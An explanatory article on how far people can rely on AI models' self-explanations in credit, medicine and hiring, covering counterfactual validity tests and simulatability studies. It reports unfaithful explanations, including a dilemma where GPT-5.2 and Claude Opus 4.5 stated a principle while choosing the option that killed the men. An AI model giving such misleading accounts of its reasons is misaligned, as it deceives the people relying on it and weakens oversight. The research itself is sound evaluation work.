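# Acting on AI Self-Explanations in Medicine, Credit and Hiring

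## What a person relies on when acting on a model's stated reasons

Banks, hospitals and employers use AI models to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. Many of these systems give reasons that people act on. How well that works depends on where the reasons came from and how much people infer from them.

The people in these three examples each act on an explanation of a model's output. A bank refuses a woman a loan and sends her a letter that a language model wrote from the output of the bank's scoring system. The letter gives high debt as the main reason, so she uses her savings to pay off part of her debt. A clinician enters the details of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 into a language model, which predicts a high risk of heart disease. The clinician asks what would have to be different for a low-risk prediction, and the model's answer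 is a blood pressure of 110. (*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) opens with this exchange.) The clinician prescribes a drug to lower the man's blood pressure. A recruiter opens a chart that breaks a rejected candidate's score into parts. A gap in employment accounts for the largest part, so she deletes that criterion from the screening rule.

The borrower has changed her own finances, and the clinician has changed another person's body. The recruiter has changed the decision system, so if the chart misled her, the mistake affects every later candidate.

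### Where the reasons come from

The clinician read a **self-explanation**, a model's own account in ordinary language of why it gave an output. The model may write it before or after the output. If the self-explanation consists of a changed input that would have led to a different output, as with the blood pressure of 110, it is a self-generated counterfactual.

The borrower read a **narrated explanation**, a language model's account of a decision that a different system made. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes how developers produce one. A scoring model estimates, for example, the probability that an applicant is a bad credit risk. An algorithm called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) then calculates how much each input moved that estimate, averaging over all combinations of inputs. The language model receives the inputs with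 the largest SHAP values, the applicant's details, the averages among accepted applicants and the decision threshold, and uses them to write the explanation. Some language models receive less information. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) considers rule systems, such as those for public housing, where a language model may see the full rules or only the request and the decision.

The recruiter's chart is a **computed explanation**, meaning an algorithm produced it by querying or analysing the decision system. SHAP is one such algorithm. Others search for a change to the input that would reverse the decision.

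Narrated explanations are often based on computed ones, and the narration can add details that the computed explanation doesn't contain. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) gives both forms for one credit prediction. In the numerical form, the loan amount of 3,632 euros contributes +0.13 towards bad risk and the applicant's age of 22 contributes −0.12. In the narrative, the model "starts by looking at the requested credit amount", and the applicant's age then pulls the assessment back. The SHAP values contain no such sequence, because SHAP averages over every order in which the inputs could enter. Narration can also reverse the direction of an input's effect. In a loan case from *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the narrative attributed a high risk to the borrower's age and income, although the computed values showed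 that both lowered it.

A reader often cannot tell whether an explanation comes from the system that made the decision. A bank's chatbot may write "I declined your application because..." when a separate scoring system declined it.

Each kind of explanation fails in a different way, so a good record for one is weak support for another. A self-explanation fails when the model's words do not match what drove its output, but it may draw on self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can have information about itself that an outside observer lacks. A language model that explains a bank's refusal has no such access to the scoring system, only the information in its prompt. Even if language models turned out to describe their own decisions very well, that would not make the borrower's letter more reliable.

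An advantage of narration is that an auditor can compare each sentence with the SHAP values or rules the narrator received. A self-explanation has no such reference text, so an evaluator has to rerun the model on altered inputs and see what it does. Computed explanations depend on the method's assumptions, such as the baseline against which a SHAP algorithm compares the applicant. But an algorithm that searches for changes that would reverse the decision can run the decision system on every candidate and discard those that don't. Any change it returns will therefore reverse the decision, whereas a language model that simply writes down a change has not run this check.

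### Counterfactual explanations

Much of the advice that people take from automated decisions has the form "had this been different, the answer would have been yes". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explanations of this form as a way to give people usable reasons without disclosing how a model works internally. A counterfactual explanation gives the actual values of some inputs and the values that would have produced a different result, with all other inputs held constant. Ideally, it describes the smallest such change. In the paper's example, a lender refuses an applicant whose income is £30,000 but would have offered the loan at £45,000.

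In symbols, let *x* be the inputs, *f*(*x*) the decision, and *d*(*x*, *x′*) a measure of how far an altered input *x′* lies from the original. The nearest counterfactual is

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

A counterfactual explanation is usually defined as the input closest to the original that would get a different decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, write the problem in this form and credit it to Wachter and colleagues, whose own version suits models that output a score. That version fixes a target score *y′* and minimises λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*), raising the weight λ until the score is close enough to the target. Martens and Provost had earlier used a similar idea in document classification, explaining a label by finding words whose removal would change it. *Axiomatic Foundations of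 Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) still gives the closest-input definition as the usual one.

A great deal hangs on the choice of *d*, as a small invented loan model makes plain. The bank computes

score = income − 2 × debt + 3 × years in current job

with income and debt in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores 20 or more. Our borrower earns £30,000, owes £12,000 and has been in her job for two years. Her score is 30 − 24 + 6 = 12, and the bank refuses her. Any of three changes would have been enough alone: a debt of £8,000, an income of £38,000, or five years in the job.

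Finding the nearest of the three changes is difficult because pounds and years have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the typical spread of that input in the data (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. If the spreads are £5,000 for debt, £8,000 for income and two years for time in the job, the three changes have distances of 0.8, 1 and 1.5, so the explanation will be about debt. At a bank whose customers' debts vary less, with a spread of £2,000, the distance for debt becomes 2, and the same woman with the same score would read that her income was too low. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) raise the same problem, using two lenders whose data produce different exchange rates between income and years of work. Neither rate need reflect what the applicant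 would find easy. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals, which at least leaves the choice to her.

### What "your debt is too high" may be taken to mean

The borrower's letter contains less than a counterfactual. It names debt and gives no figure. She could read any of the following into it:

1. Her debt influenced the decision.
2. Lower debt, with nothing else changed, would have reversed the decision.
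3. She is able to lower her debt.
4. Lowering it would make her more likely to repay the new loan.
5. The bank will approve her when she returns with the lower debt.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails.

A factor can influence a decision even when changing that factor alone would not reverse it. If the bank's pass mark were 40, clearing the whole debt would bring her score only to 36. The letter would be right about the debt, but she would have spent her savings and still been refused. To pass, she would also need two more years in the job, which would bring her score to 42. Those two years without the repayment would leave her at 18. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) calls such statements "reasons without recourse". In the paper's toy model, people under 60 get a loan if they have saved at least 60,000, but people aged 60 and over are refused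 however much they have saved.

"Influenced" is ambiguous because an input can change a score a lot without changing the decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives the example of a system with three inputs, a score of 22 and a threshold of 1. SHAP assigns the third input a weight of 10 and the other two a weight of 6 each. Removing the third input lowers the score to 2, which is still above the threshold, so the decision stays the same. The decision changes only if the other two are both removed. A chart of weights like the recruiter's therefore cannot alone show whether the input with the largest weight changed the decision about the candidate.

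With the pass mark back at 20, a debt of £8,000 would have reversed the borrower's refusal, but she may be unable to reach that figure if her wages go on rent and she has no savings. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Singh, Dourish and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker case, in which an applicant learns that the lender would have approved the loan had there been no defaults in the previous five years. That may be true, but the applicant can't undo a default. In planning terms, the paper says, a counterfactual gives a starting state and a goal state but leaves out the actions between them.

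Suppose her brother lends her £4,000 that no credit file will record, and she uses it to pay down the debt. The debt on file falls to £8,000 and her score rises to 20, but she still owes the same amount in total. This is gaming, which changes only the prediction, whereas improvement changes the outcome the model is meant to predict. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) gives a similar example from hiring, where certain CV keywords may be associated with being qualified, but adding them doesn't make an applicant better at the job.

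Or she pays the £4,000 out of her wages over six months and becomes a safer borrower, but the bank has had a bad half-year and raised its pass mark to 25, so her score of 20 is no longer enough. Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders routinely retrain their models, sometimes because borrowers have changed their behaviour in response to earlier explanations. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) treats this last case as a separate problem, because applicants may follow the advice and still fail as a result of their own actions. Wachter and colleagues suggested that a lender could agree by contract to approve anyone who made the stated change within a set period. Without such an agreement, a counterfactual describes the model only as it was on the day of the decision.

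These five readings need different kinds of evidence. Anyone who can run the scoring system on altered inputs can test whether debt affected the decision and whether lower debt would reverse it. The other three depend on facts outside the model: what the borrower can afford, whether paying off debt makes people better at repaying, and whether the bank will keep to its terms. So even a perfectly faithful account of the model can support only the first two. The reasons that US credit law requires lenders to give may support only the first, since they can justify a decision without explaining how to get a different one.

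Not every reader needs all five. A borrower who only wants the money can do without the fourth, but the bank needs it. The fourth matters most to the clinician, because no one treats a patient in order to change a model's output. The recruiter needs the employment gap to also explain the rejection of candidates whose charts she never opened, which the list doesn't include.

### Observing and intervening

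It is hard to establish from a model whether a change would improve the real outcome, because models mostly learn from observation, such as finding that a person has little debt. Advice concerns intervention, such as reducing her debt.

A bank's records may show that people with little debt usually repay. Some of them have little debt because they have steady incomes and careful habits, which also keep their payments on time. If a borrower with an erratic income has a relative clear her debt, she joins the low-debt group, but her income is still erratic, and she may repay only a little better than she would have otherwise, or no better. The pattern in the records was real, and the model was right to use it for prediction, but the pattern doesn't show what happens when somebody pays off a debt.

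A counterfactual explanation falls between the two. Entering a lower debt into the scoring system and running it again is an intervention, but only on the system's input. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that causes inside a computer system are easier to find than causes in nature because one can change the input and look at the output. They add that the result does not necessarily reveal anything about causes outside the system. Wachter and colleagues openly accepted this limit. Their method treats inputs as if they were independent, and they warned that a rise in income that comes with a change of career could invalidate the advice.

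Our borrower can run into this problem. She finds a job that pays £32,000 and uses the extra money to reduce her debt to £8,000. The model gave 20 when only the debt figure was changed, but it now gives her 32 − 16 + 0 = 16 because the new job has reset her years of employment to zero. The bank refuses her again, even though her income and debt have both improved. Formal causal models are designed to trace such knock-on effects.

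The clinician faces the same gap between the model's prediction and the real outcome, with more at stake. Changing the patient's blood pressure from 135 to 110 on the input form shows how the model uses that number. Many of the people in its training data with a pressure of 110 may never have had high blood pressure, and they may differ from this patient in diet, weight or the state of their arteries. A drug that lowers his pressure to 110 doesn't change that history, and it has other effects. The model's statement that it would have predicted low risk at 110 could be correct even if the drug reduces his chance of heart disease by much less than the change in the prediction.

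## Checking whether the change a model names flips its own decision

The clinician can change the blood pressure entry from 135 to 110, ask the model again, and see whether it really predicts low risk. This takes minutes and requires only access to the model.

### Running the test

The test has four steps:

1. Give the model the case and record its decision, together with the exact wording of the prompt.
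2. Ask what would have to be different for the other decision, and have the model write out the altered case with its values. Nobody can test "a lower blood pressure", but anyone can test 110.
3. Open a new conversation and enter the altered case in the original wording, without mentioning the first decision or the explanation.
4. Compare the new decision with the one the explanation promised.

If the two match, the counterfactual is valid. Researchers usually report the percentage of valid counterfactuals across many cases.

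The system rerun in step 3 must be the one that made the decision. The borrower's letter is a narrated explanation, so her bank would have to rerun the scoring system with a lower debt figure. Rerunning the language model that wrote the letter would not show whether less debt changes the loan decision.

Step 3 needs a new conversation because the model has just written in the old one that 110 would mean low risk. With that sentence still in its input, it can produce "low risk" merely by staying consistent, and the sentence won't be there when the model assesses the next patient with a pressure of 110. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne and colleagues call independent evaluation essential for this reason and credit the point to *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* by Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025).

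Earlier decisions left in the prompt can strongly affect later ones. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested models on borderline applications with three past cases in the prompt. Switching only the recorded outcomes of those cases from denial to approval raised the approval rate in every model. Luna and Haiku each had 32 applications that they had decided the same way twice without past cases. Even on these, the switch raised the approval rate by 28 percentage points for Luna and 31 for Haiku. The past outcomes belonged to other applicants, so a model's own earlier verdict on the same patient could have a larger or smaller effect.

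### Telling a flip from chance

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same record can produce different decisions. Suppose the model predicts high risk for this patient in 70% of runs, and lowering his pressure to 110 does not change that rate. A single run at 110 will still return low risk 30% of the time, and the clinician will then conclude that the explanation was right.

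The remedy is to run both versions repeatedly and compare how often each decision appears. With *n* runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between the two percentages is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

which is 22 percentage points for 10 runs, 13 for 30 and 10 for 50. Chance alone quite often produces differences of one standard error but seldom more than two. Ten runs of each version can therefore just about establish a shift of 50 points, and a shift of 20 points takes about 50 runs.

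In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used 30 responses per prompt. They counted an edit as changing a model's behaviour if the behaviour became at least 50 percentage points more or less frequent, and as leaving it unchanged if the shift was 15 points or less. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output range of a short programming function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

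Many developers set a model's temperature to 0, which makes it pick the most probable word each time. This removes most of the randomness, but decisions can still vary for other reasons. *Judged in Company* (2026) reports that on two judging tasks, grading and rating harm, numerical noise in the computation changed 0.5–2.1% of decisions. Rewording the instruction or renaming the data fields, whichever had the larger effect, changed 4.2–8.4%. Judging an item alongside different items changed 11–22%. An evaluator should therefore enter the altered case alone and change nothing in the prompt except the values under test.

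### One suggestion that overshoots and one that fails

A valid counterfactual can still be useless. A counterfactual describing a 30-year-old woman with excellent readings would flip the model's prediction to low risk, but the clinician would learn nothing from it about this patient. Researchers therefore also measure minimality, which is whether the counterfactual changes the case no more than needed to flip the prediction.

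Suppose that for this man, with his age and cholesterol unchanged, the model predicts low risk at any pressure up to 125 and high risk above that. The clinician does not know this. The suggestion of 110 passes the test, but a clinician who followed it would aim to lower his pressure by 25 points when 10 would have changed the prediction. If the model had suggested 130, the patient could have taken a drug to reach it and the model would still have predicted high risk.

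Mayne and colleagues put a number on the overshoot with Gower's distance, which expresses each change as a fraction of that input's full range and averages over all the inputs:

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\max(z_k)-\min(z_k)}$$

Here *z* and *z′* are the original and altered cases and *p* is the number of inputs. The result runs from 0 for identical cases to 1 for cases at opposite ends of every input's range. Excess distance is the distance to the model's suggestion minus the distance to the nearest case that would have flipped the decision.

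The heart-disease data have four inputs, and blood pressure ranges from 110 to 180. Moving from 135 to 110 gives a distance of (25 ÷ 70) ÷ 4, or 0.089. The smallest change that flips the decision, from 135 to 125, has a distance of 0.036, so the excess is about 0.054. The suggestion of 130 doesn't flip the decision, so it gets no excess distance, because the measure covers only valid counterfactuals. A model can therefore have a low average excess and a high failure rate, so readers need both figures.

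### Seven models and three complete datasets

Measuring excess distance requires knowing the nearest flip, which for ordinary patient or loan records would mean searching an enormous number of possible cases. Mayne and colleagues avoided this by building datasets small enough to cover completely. Each contains every combination of its inputs:

- **Income:** age and education, used to predict whether a US resident earns more than $50,000 (1,920 combinations).
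- **House prices:** floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, used to predict whether a house costs more than $1.5 million (1,600 combinations).
- **Heart disease:** age, sex, systolic blood pressure and total cholesterol, used to predict whether a patient has the disease (1,936 combinations).

Each model made a prediction for every combination, which gave a full map of its decisions. The predictions did not have to be right about people's actual incomes or heart conditions, since the test checks each model only against its own answers. The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3.

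The researchers then asked each model to revise every case so that its own answer would have been the opposite. In the unconstrained setting, they gave no further instructions. In the minimal setting, they asked for the smallest change that would flip the answer, explained Gower's distance, and told the model to put the revised case just across its decision boundary. They then looked up each revised case on the map to see what the model had independently predicted for it.

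| Dataset | Valid when unconstrained (average) | Valid when minimal (average) | o3's excess distance, unconstrained | o3's excess distance, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 20% | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 0.50 | 0.02 |

With no constraint, o3's counterfactuals were valid in every case on all three datasets, but they overshot by 16%, 42% and 50% of the data's span. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 returned the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. The 50% figure is for heart disease, where blood pressure is one of four inputs, so moving it from one end of its range to the other adds 25%. An average excess of 50% is therefore equivalent to moving two inputs across their whole range unnecessarily.

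Asking for a minimal change removed most of the overshoot but also most of the validity. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did best on the income data, where 67% of its counterfactuals were valid, but on house prices only 18% were. For o3 the figures were 50%, 40% and 32%. The valid counterfactuals were close to the decision boundary largely because the models made tiny edits to every case, which flip the decision when the case is already near the boundary. On average the models found the smallest change that would flip the decision in 15% of cases, up from 3% without the constraint, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

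People who want to act on an explanation usually ask for the easiest change, but in these experiments that request was the most likely to produce a change that did not flip the model's decision.

The pattern held across several variations, most of which Mayne and colleagues ran on Llama 3.3 70B. Under three other distance measures, Llama's unconstrained counterfactuals were always valid, and its minimal ones were valid about 12% of the time. Twenty rewordings of each request made little difference, and none produced counterfactuals that were both valid and minimal. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 for every model except o3, which had run at 1 throughout, did not produce any either.

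### Why the models miss

A model could fail this test even with full knowledge of itself if its decisions were too unstable to have a boundary it could find. Mayne and colleagues checked for this instability by having Llama 3.3 70B repeat the income predictions under 50 rewordings of the question. The answers varied only within a narrow band, and 91.4% of the counterfactuals that originally failed did so under all 50 rewordings.

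Poor arithmetic was another possible explanation for the failures. The researchers gave the models a house and four alternatives and asked which was nearest by Gower's distance. Models without extended reasoning chose correctly in 58–72% of trials, so arithmetic may have held them back. The reasoning models scored 98–100%. Although o3 made no mistakes on this test, it still failed on at least half of its minimal counterfactuals.

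A model that doesn't rerun itself can find its own boundary only by predicting its answer to a case it has not yet judged. Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning traces from the larger DeepSeek-R1 model and found no attempt at this. The traces treated the task as a question about the housing market, noting for example that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price. A six-step prompt that told the model to predict its own answer to at least five candidate cases raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the overshoot grew slightly. Mayne and colleagues suggest that training is the cause, because neither the text that models learn from nor the usual rewards afterwards favour accurate predictions of their own behaviour in another conversation.

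Karvonen and colleagues tried that missing training. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on the measured results of edits to their own prompts, and both became substantially better at saying whether a given edit would change what they had done. They were then about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger outside model that saw only the transcript. A different model trained on the same records also predicted the effects of edits as well as the model the records described. These results show no sign of inside knowledge, and the training seems to have taught facts about the model's behaviour that any observer could learn.

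Asking a model beforehand what will decide a case does not solve the problem. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models which sub-questions would be decisive, then generated many full responses to find the points on which they split. The models' forecasts had little relation to those points.

The newest models in Mayne and colleagues' study, o3 and GPT-4.1, date from April 2025, and no one appears to have published the same test on the frontier models of late 2026. Newer models may well do better, but general ability was a poor predictor of success among the seven models tested, so a strong score on other benchmarks can't replace running the test.

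### Why edits to text look more successful

Earlier studies of validity alone had mixed results. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found, across several model families and datasets, that models sometimes had difficulty producing a counterfactual, and that their later predictions often disagreed with the counterfactuals they produced. *Mind the Gap* (Randl and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that counterfactuals from models with 1 to 70 billion parameters do not necessarily change the prediction.

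Model size explains some of that disagreement. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then made a minimal edit to the text, meant to reverse its own label, and classified the edited version separately. On film reviews with the basic prompt, the smallest Llama model flipped its own label 3% of the time and the largest 82%. Across all settings, each doubling in size was associated with a rise of 11.9 percentage points in the flip rate. The rate cannot keep rising that fast for long, and it had nearly levelled off between the 32- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models, both at 92–95% with the basic prompt.

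Large models reversed their own labels nine times in ten when asked for minimal edits to text, but usually failed to when the edits were to a table. The two studies use "minimal" differently. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived, and they state that they did not look for the smallest possible edit. In the example they give for their prompts, a "dull, predictable" film becomes "engaging, enjoyable". Few words change, but the review moves from one end of the scale to the other, as o3's houses did. To make such an edit, a model needs to know which words sound positive, but not where its own boundary between positive and negative lies. Blood pressure and debt have no opposites to swap in, so the model has to choose a number, and its decision flips only if that number is past the boundary.

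The same reading explains why model size mattered so much in Kalyvas and colleagues' experiments but not in Mayne and colleagues'. The smallest models Kalyvas and colleagues tested could not reliably write a text with the opposite label. All seven models Mayne and colleagues tested were large enough to produce a change that crossed the decision boundary, and the larger ones were not clearly better at finding that boundary.

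Medical exam questions fall between the two kinds of task. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models to make the smallest realistic change to a patient's case that would make a specified different answer correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. In 57% of the failures, the answer did not change to the specified one. For example, one model changed a patient with an inflamed bowel from a man to a woman, but its answer stayed the same. In another 26%, the answer changed but the model had rewritten too much of the case. Medical knowledge was not enough, since DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B answered 82% of the original questions correctly but produced valid changes for 10%. The test was stricter than checking whether the answer changed at all, because the new answer had to be the specified one. Automated judges decided which changes were plausible, and no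 clinician checked their decisions.

Kalyvas and colleagues also varied the prompt. In one version, the model first listed the words behind its label and then edited only those. This version produced the edits closest to the original in 15 of 20 settings, and the edits that best matched the words human annotators had marked as evidence, also in 15 of 20. They conclude that the prompt made explanations look better while lowering the flip rate. But compared with the basic prompt, the flip rate rose in 11 settings and fell in 9, and the average barely moved. The drop was consistent only in the three largest Qwen models, whose flip rate fell on both tasks, for example from 94% to 83% for the largest on film reviews. Either way, an edit that looks sensible to a human reader is weak evidence that it will flip the model's decision.

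Letting the model see the original exchange while it wrote its edit helped, giving the highest flip rate in 12 of the 20 settings. The rule about a fresh conversation applies to the re-run, not to the request for an explanation.

### When the explanation names a factor but no value

Many self-explanations don't include a counterfactual. A model may write that it chose a drug because of its safety, without stating how much less safe the drug would have to be for the model to choose another. The evaluator then has to choose the change to test, usually by removing the factor or setting it to a neutral value.

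In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model also named the attribute that mattered most. The researchers fitted a regression to thousands of earlier choices to estimate how much weight the model gave each attribute. The regression predicted 80% of the models' choices on new pairs, but the attribute it identified as decisive matched the one the model named only 61% of the time.

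They also changed the attributes directly in 400 choices between drugs, removing one attribute at a time or setting it to medium for both drugs, and had GPT-5-mini choose again. The paper reports that the choices still depended on the attributes in a systematic way, and that the stated reasons still matched the inferred ones only in part. When an evaluator runs such a test on a single case, removing an attribute can leave the choice unchanged even if it mattered, because the remaining attributes may favour the same option.

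An evaluator can also change the case first and then check the explanation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes adding one detail to a case, for instance that an employee who stayed late to finish a colleague's report did so secretly. If the model's judgement changes, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. This method catches influences the model leaves out, which testing only its stated reasons would miss.

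### Using the suggestion as a starting point

A clinician who can rerun the model can use its suggestion of 110 even though it overshoots. The prediction is high at 135 and low at 110, so the boundary lies somewhere between them. The clinician repeatedly halves the gap, trying 122 (low), 128 (high), 125 (low) and 126 (high), which places the boundary between 125 and 126. At 30 runs per value, these four tests take 120 short queries. The result is a computed explanation, so its validity no longer depends on how well the model predicts its own decisions.

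The method assumes that the prediction changes only once between the two values. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows how this can fail with a random forest, a common type of model that combines many decision trees. In its example, working the extra hours suggested by a counterfactual explanation changes the decision, but working even more hours changes it back. Similarly, if the test used a blood pressure of 125 and the patient's falls to 118, the test needs to be run again at 118.

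The search takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) studied models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing, in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* Explanations computed by an algorithm were considerably more trustworthy than the models' own, but required a prohibitive amount of computation. Using the self-explanation to choose where the algorithm should look first gave similar quality with as little as a tenth of the computation.

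Some developers design the decision procedure so that its stated reasons must pass the test. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system that uses explicit conditions to match patients to clinical trials. If it rejects a patient because a trial accepts only stage IV cancer, changing the stage to IV must change the decision. The paper proves that this holds for any condition the system cites as pivotal. The proof takes the written conditions as given, so a mistake in translating the trial's rules into those conditions would produce a wrong decision that still passes the test.

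## Checking whether stated reasons predict the model's behaviour on similar cases

A clinician who has confirmed that a blood pressure of 110 changes the prediction knows only what the model predicts for two versions of one patient. Many rules would produce those two results. The model might predict high risk for everyone with a pressure above 125, for only the men in that group, or for only those over 55. These rules give the same predictions for this patient but different ones for a 50-year-old woman with a pressure of 135. A clinic that set a blood-pressure target for all its patients after one valid counterfactual would be guessing which rule the model follows. A recruiter who rewrites a screening rule takes a bigger risk, because the new rule applies to candidates whose files she will never open.

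*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne and colleagues, includes an example in which two models gave different reasons for the same prediction. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a sales employee on a low salary would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 gave her short time there, at most two years, as the strongest reason. Sonnet 4.5 emphasised her low pay and entry-level job despite her age and degree. The researchers then described an employee who had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years, but was otherwise the same. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet 4.5 predicted that she would leave. Each model's stated reason pointed to its second prediction, which nobody could have worked out from the identical first predictions.

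### Measuring what an explanation adds

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on other inputs. The observer, or predictor, can be a person or another language model. The test has four steps:

1. The model decides a case and explains its decision.
2. The model separately decides a second, similar case.
3. The predictor sees both cases and the first decision, and predicts the second decision.
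4. The predictor tries again with the explanation added.

The simulatability gain is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. A predictor that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most five points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

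A value of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means that they added nothing, and a negative value means that they made predictions worse. For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.50% of the time without its explanations and 82.05% with them:

$$\frac{0.8205 - 0.7250}{1 - 0.7250} = \frac{0.0955}{0.2750} \approx 0.347$$

In 1,000 predictions, the explanations reduced the number of errors from 275 to about 180. This is a net reduction, so the explanations might have corrected 95 errors and caused none, or corrected 150 and caused 55.

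A low normalised gain does not always mean the explanation is poor. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), researchers trained a model to behave more in line with the rules it stated. Afterwards, predictors not shown the rules were right 78.5% of the time, up from 73.0%. The model had become easier to predict, so its explanations had less room to improve predictions.

### Eighteen models on health, business and ethics data

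Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and self-driving-car dilemmas. Except for the dilemmas, both cases in a pair came from the dataset and differed in at most two features. This avoids the impossible cases that editing can create, such as one earlier method's example of a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later.

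Every model's explanations helped predict its behaviour on similar cases. Averaged over five predictor models, the raw gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and the normalised gains from 11% to 37%. Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models.

These results are compatible with the poor record of self-generated counterfactuals. To write a valid minimal counterfactual, a model must find the exact point at which its decision flips. A reason such as "short tenure" only has to indicate the direction in which tenure affects the decision, and the predictor then uses it to estimate what the model will decide in similar cases.

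The normalised gain also varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the car dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions on the dilemmas worse, with a normalised gain of −30.4%.

Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict too many changes. Without an explanation, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a new answer in 35% of the cases where the answer had stayed the same. Explanations cut that to 18%. The two strongest predictors made this mistake less often and gained only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three, so a more capable reader may get less from the same explanation.

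A language model can also make its predictions without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the labels that text classifiers would assign. Given only the task and the label names, the predictors scored above 70% on several datasets, and adding explanations changed few of their answers. For one group of biographies, an explanation that tied "dentist" to words such as "teeth" gave the same average score as one that listed academic words as evidence against "dentist". The predictors were probably classifying the biographies themselves. When the researchers hid the label names, the best-scoring explanation was one that revealed them. A predictor may therefore gain little because it did not use a good explanation, or gain a lot because the explanation leaked the answer.

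### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the second case wrong after reading it. The rate of highly misleading explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, and was 7.7% for GPT-5.2. An explanation counts even if the predictors were already wrong before reading it, so some of these explanations failed to correct an error rather than causing one.

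One of GPT-5.2's misleading explanations concerned a car with failed brakes. If the car continued, it would hit a barrier and kill four men inside. If it swerved, it would kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that keeping to the current path is generally preferable to swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the sexes, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, although its stated principle predicted that it would continue. In both versions it chose the option that killed the men, which its explanation did not mention. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. The researchers ran each version only once per model, so chance could have played a part.

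Most misleading explanations did not fit the pattern of that case, which suggests a model concealing a bias. The researchers compared how often explanations misled when a given feature differed between the two cases and when it didn't. In the income data, explanations were about 1.4 or 1.6 times as likely to mislead when education differed (the paper gives both figures), and about 1.3 times as likely when occupation differed. Sex, race and age made almost no difference. In the breast cancer data, the highest ratio was 1.83, for whether the patient had received radiation therapy.

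Those findings matter for advice because people can act on education, occupation and treatment. An auditor who checked only whether explanations hid the influence of race or sex would have missed the features that caused the most problems. Individual cases still need checking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned over $50,000, and its explanation gave her occupation as the dominant factor. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, but the model reversed its prediction for a black, divorced woman with the same job.

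### What human readers gain

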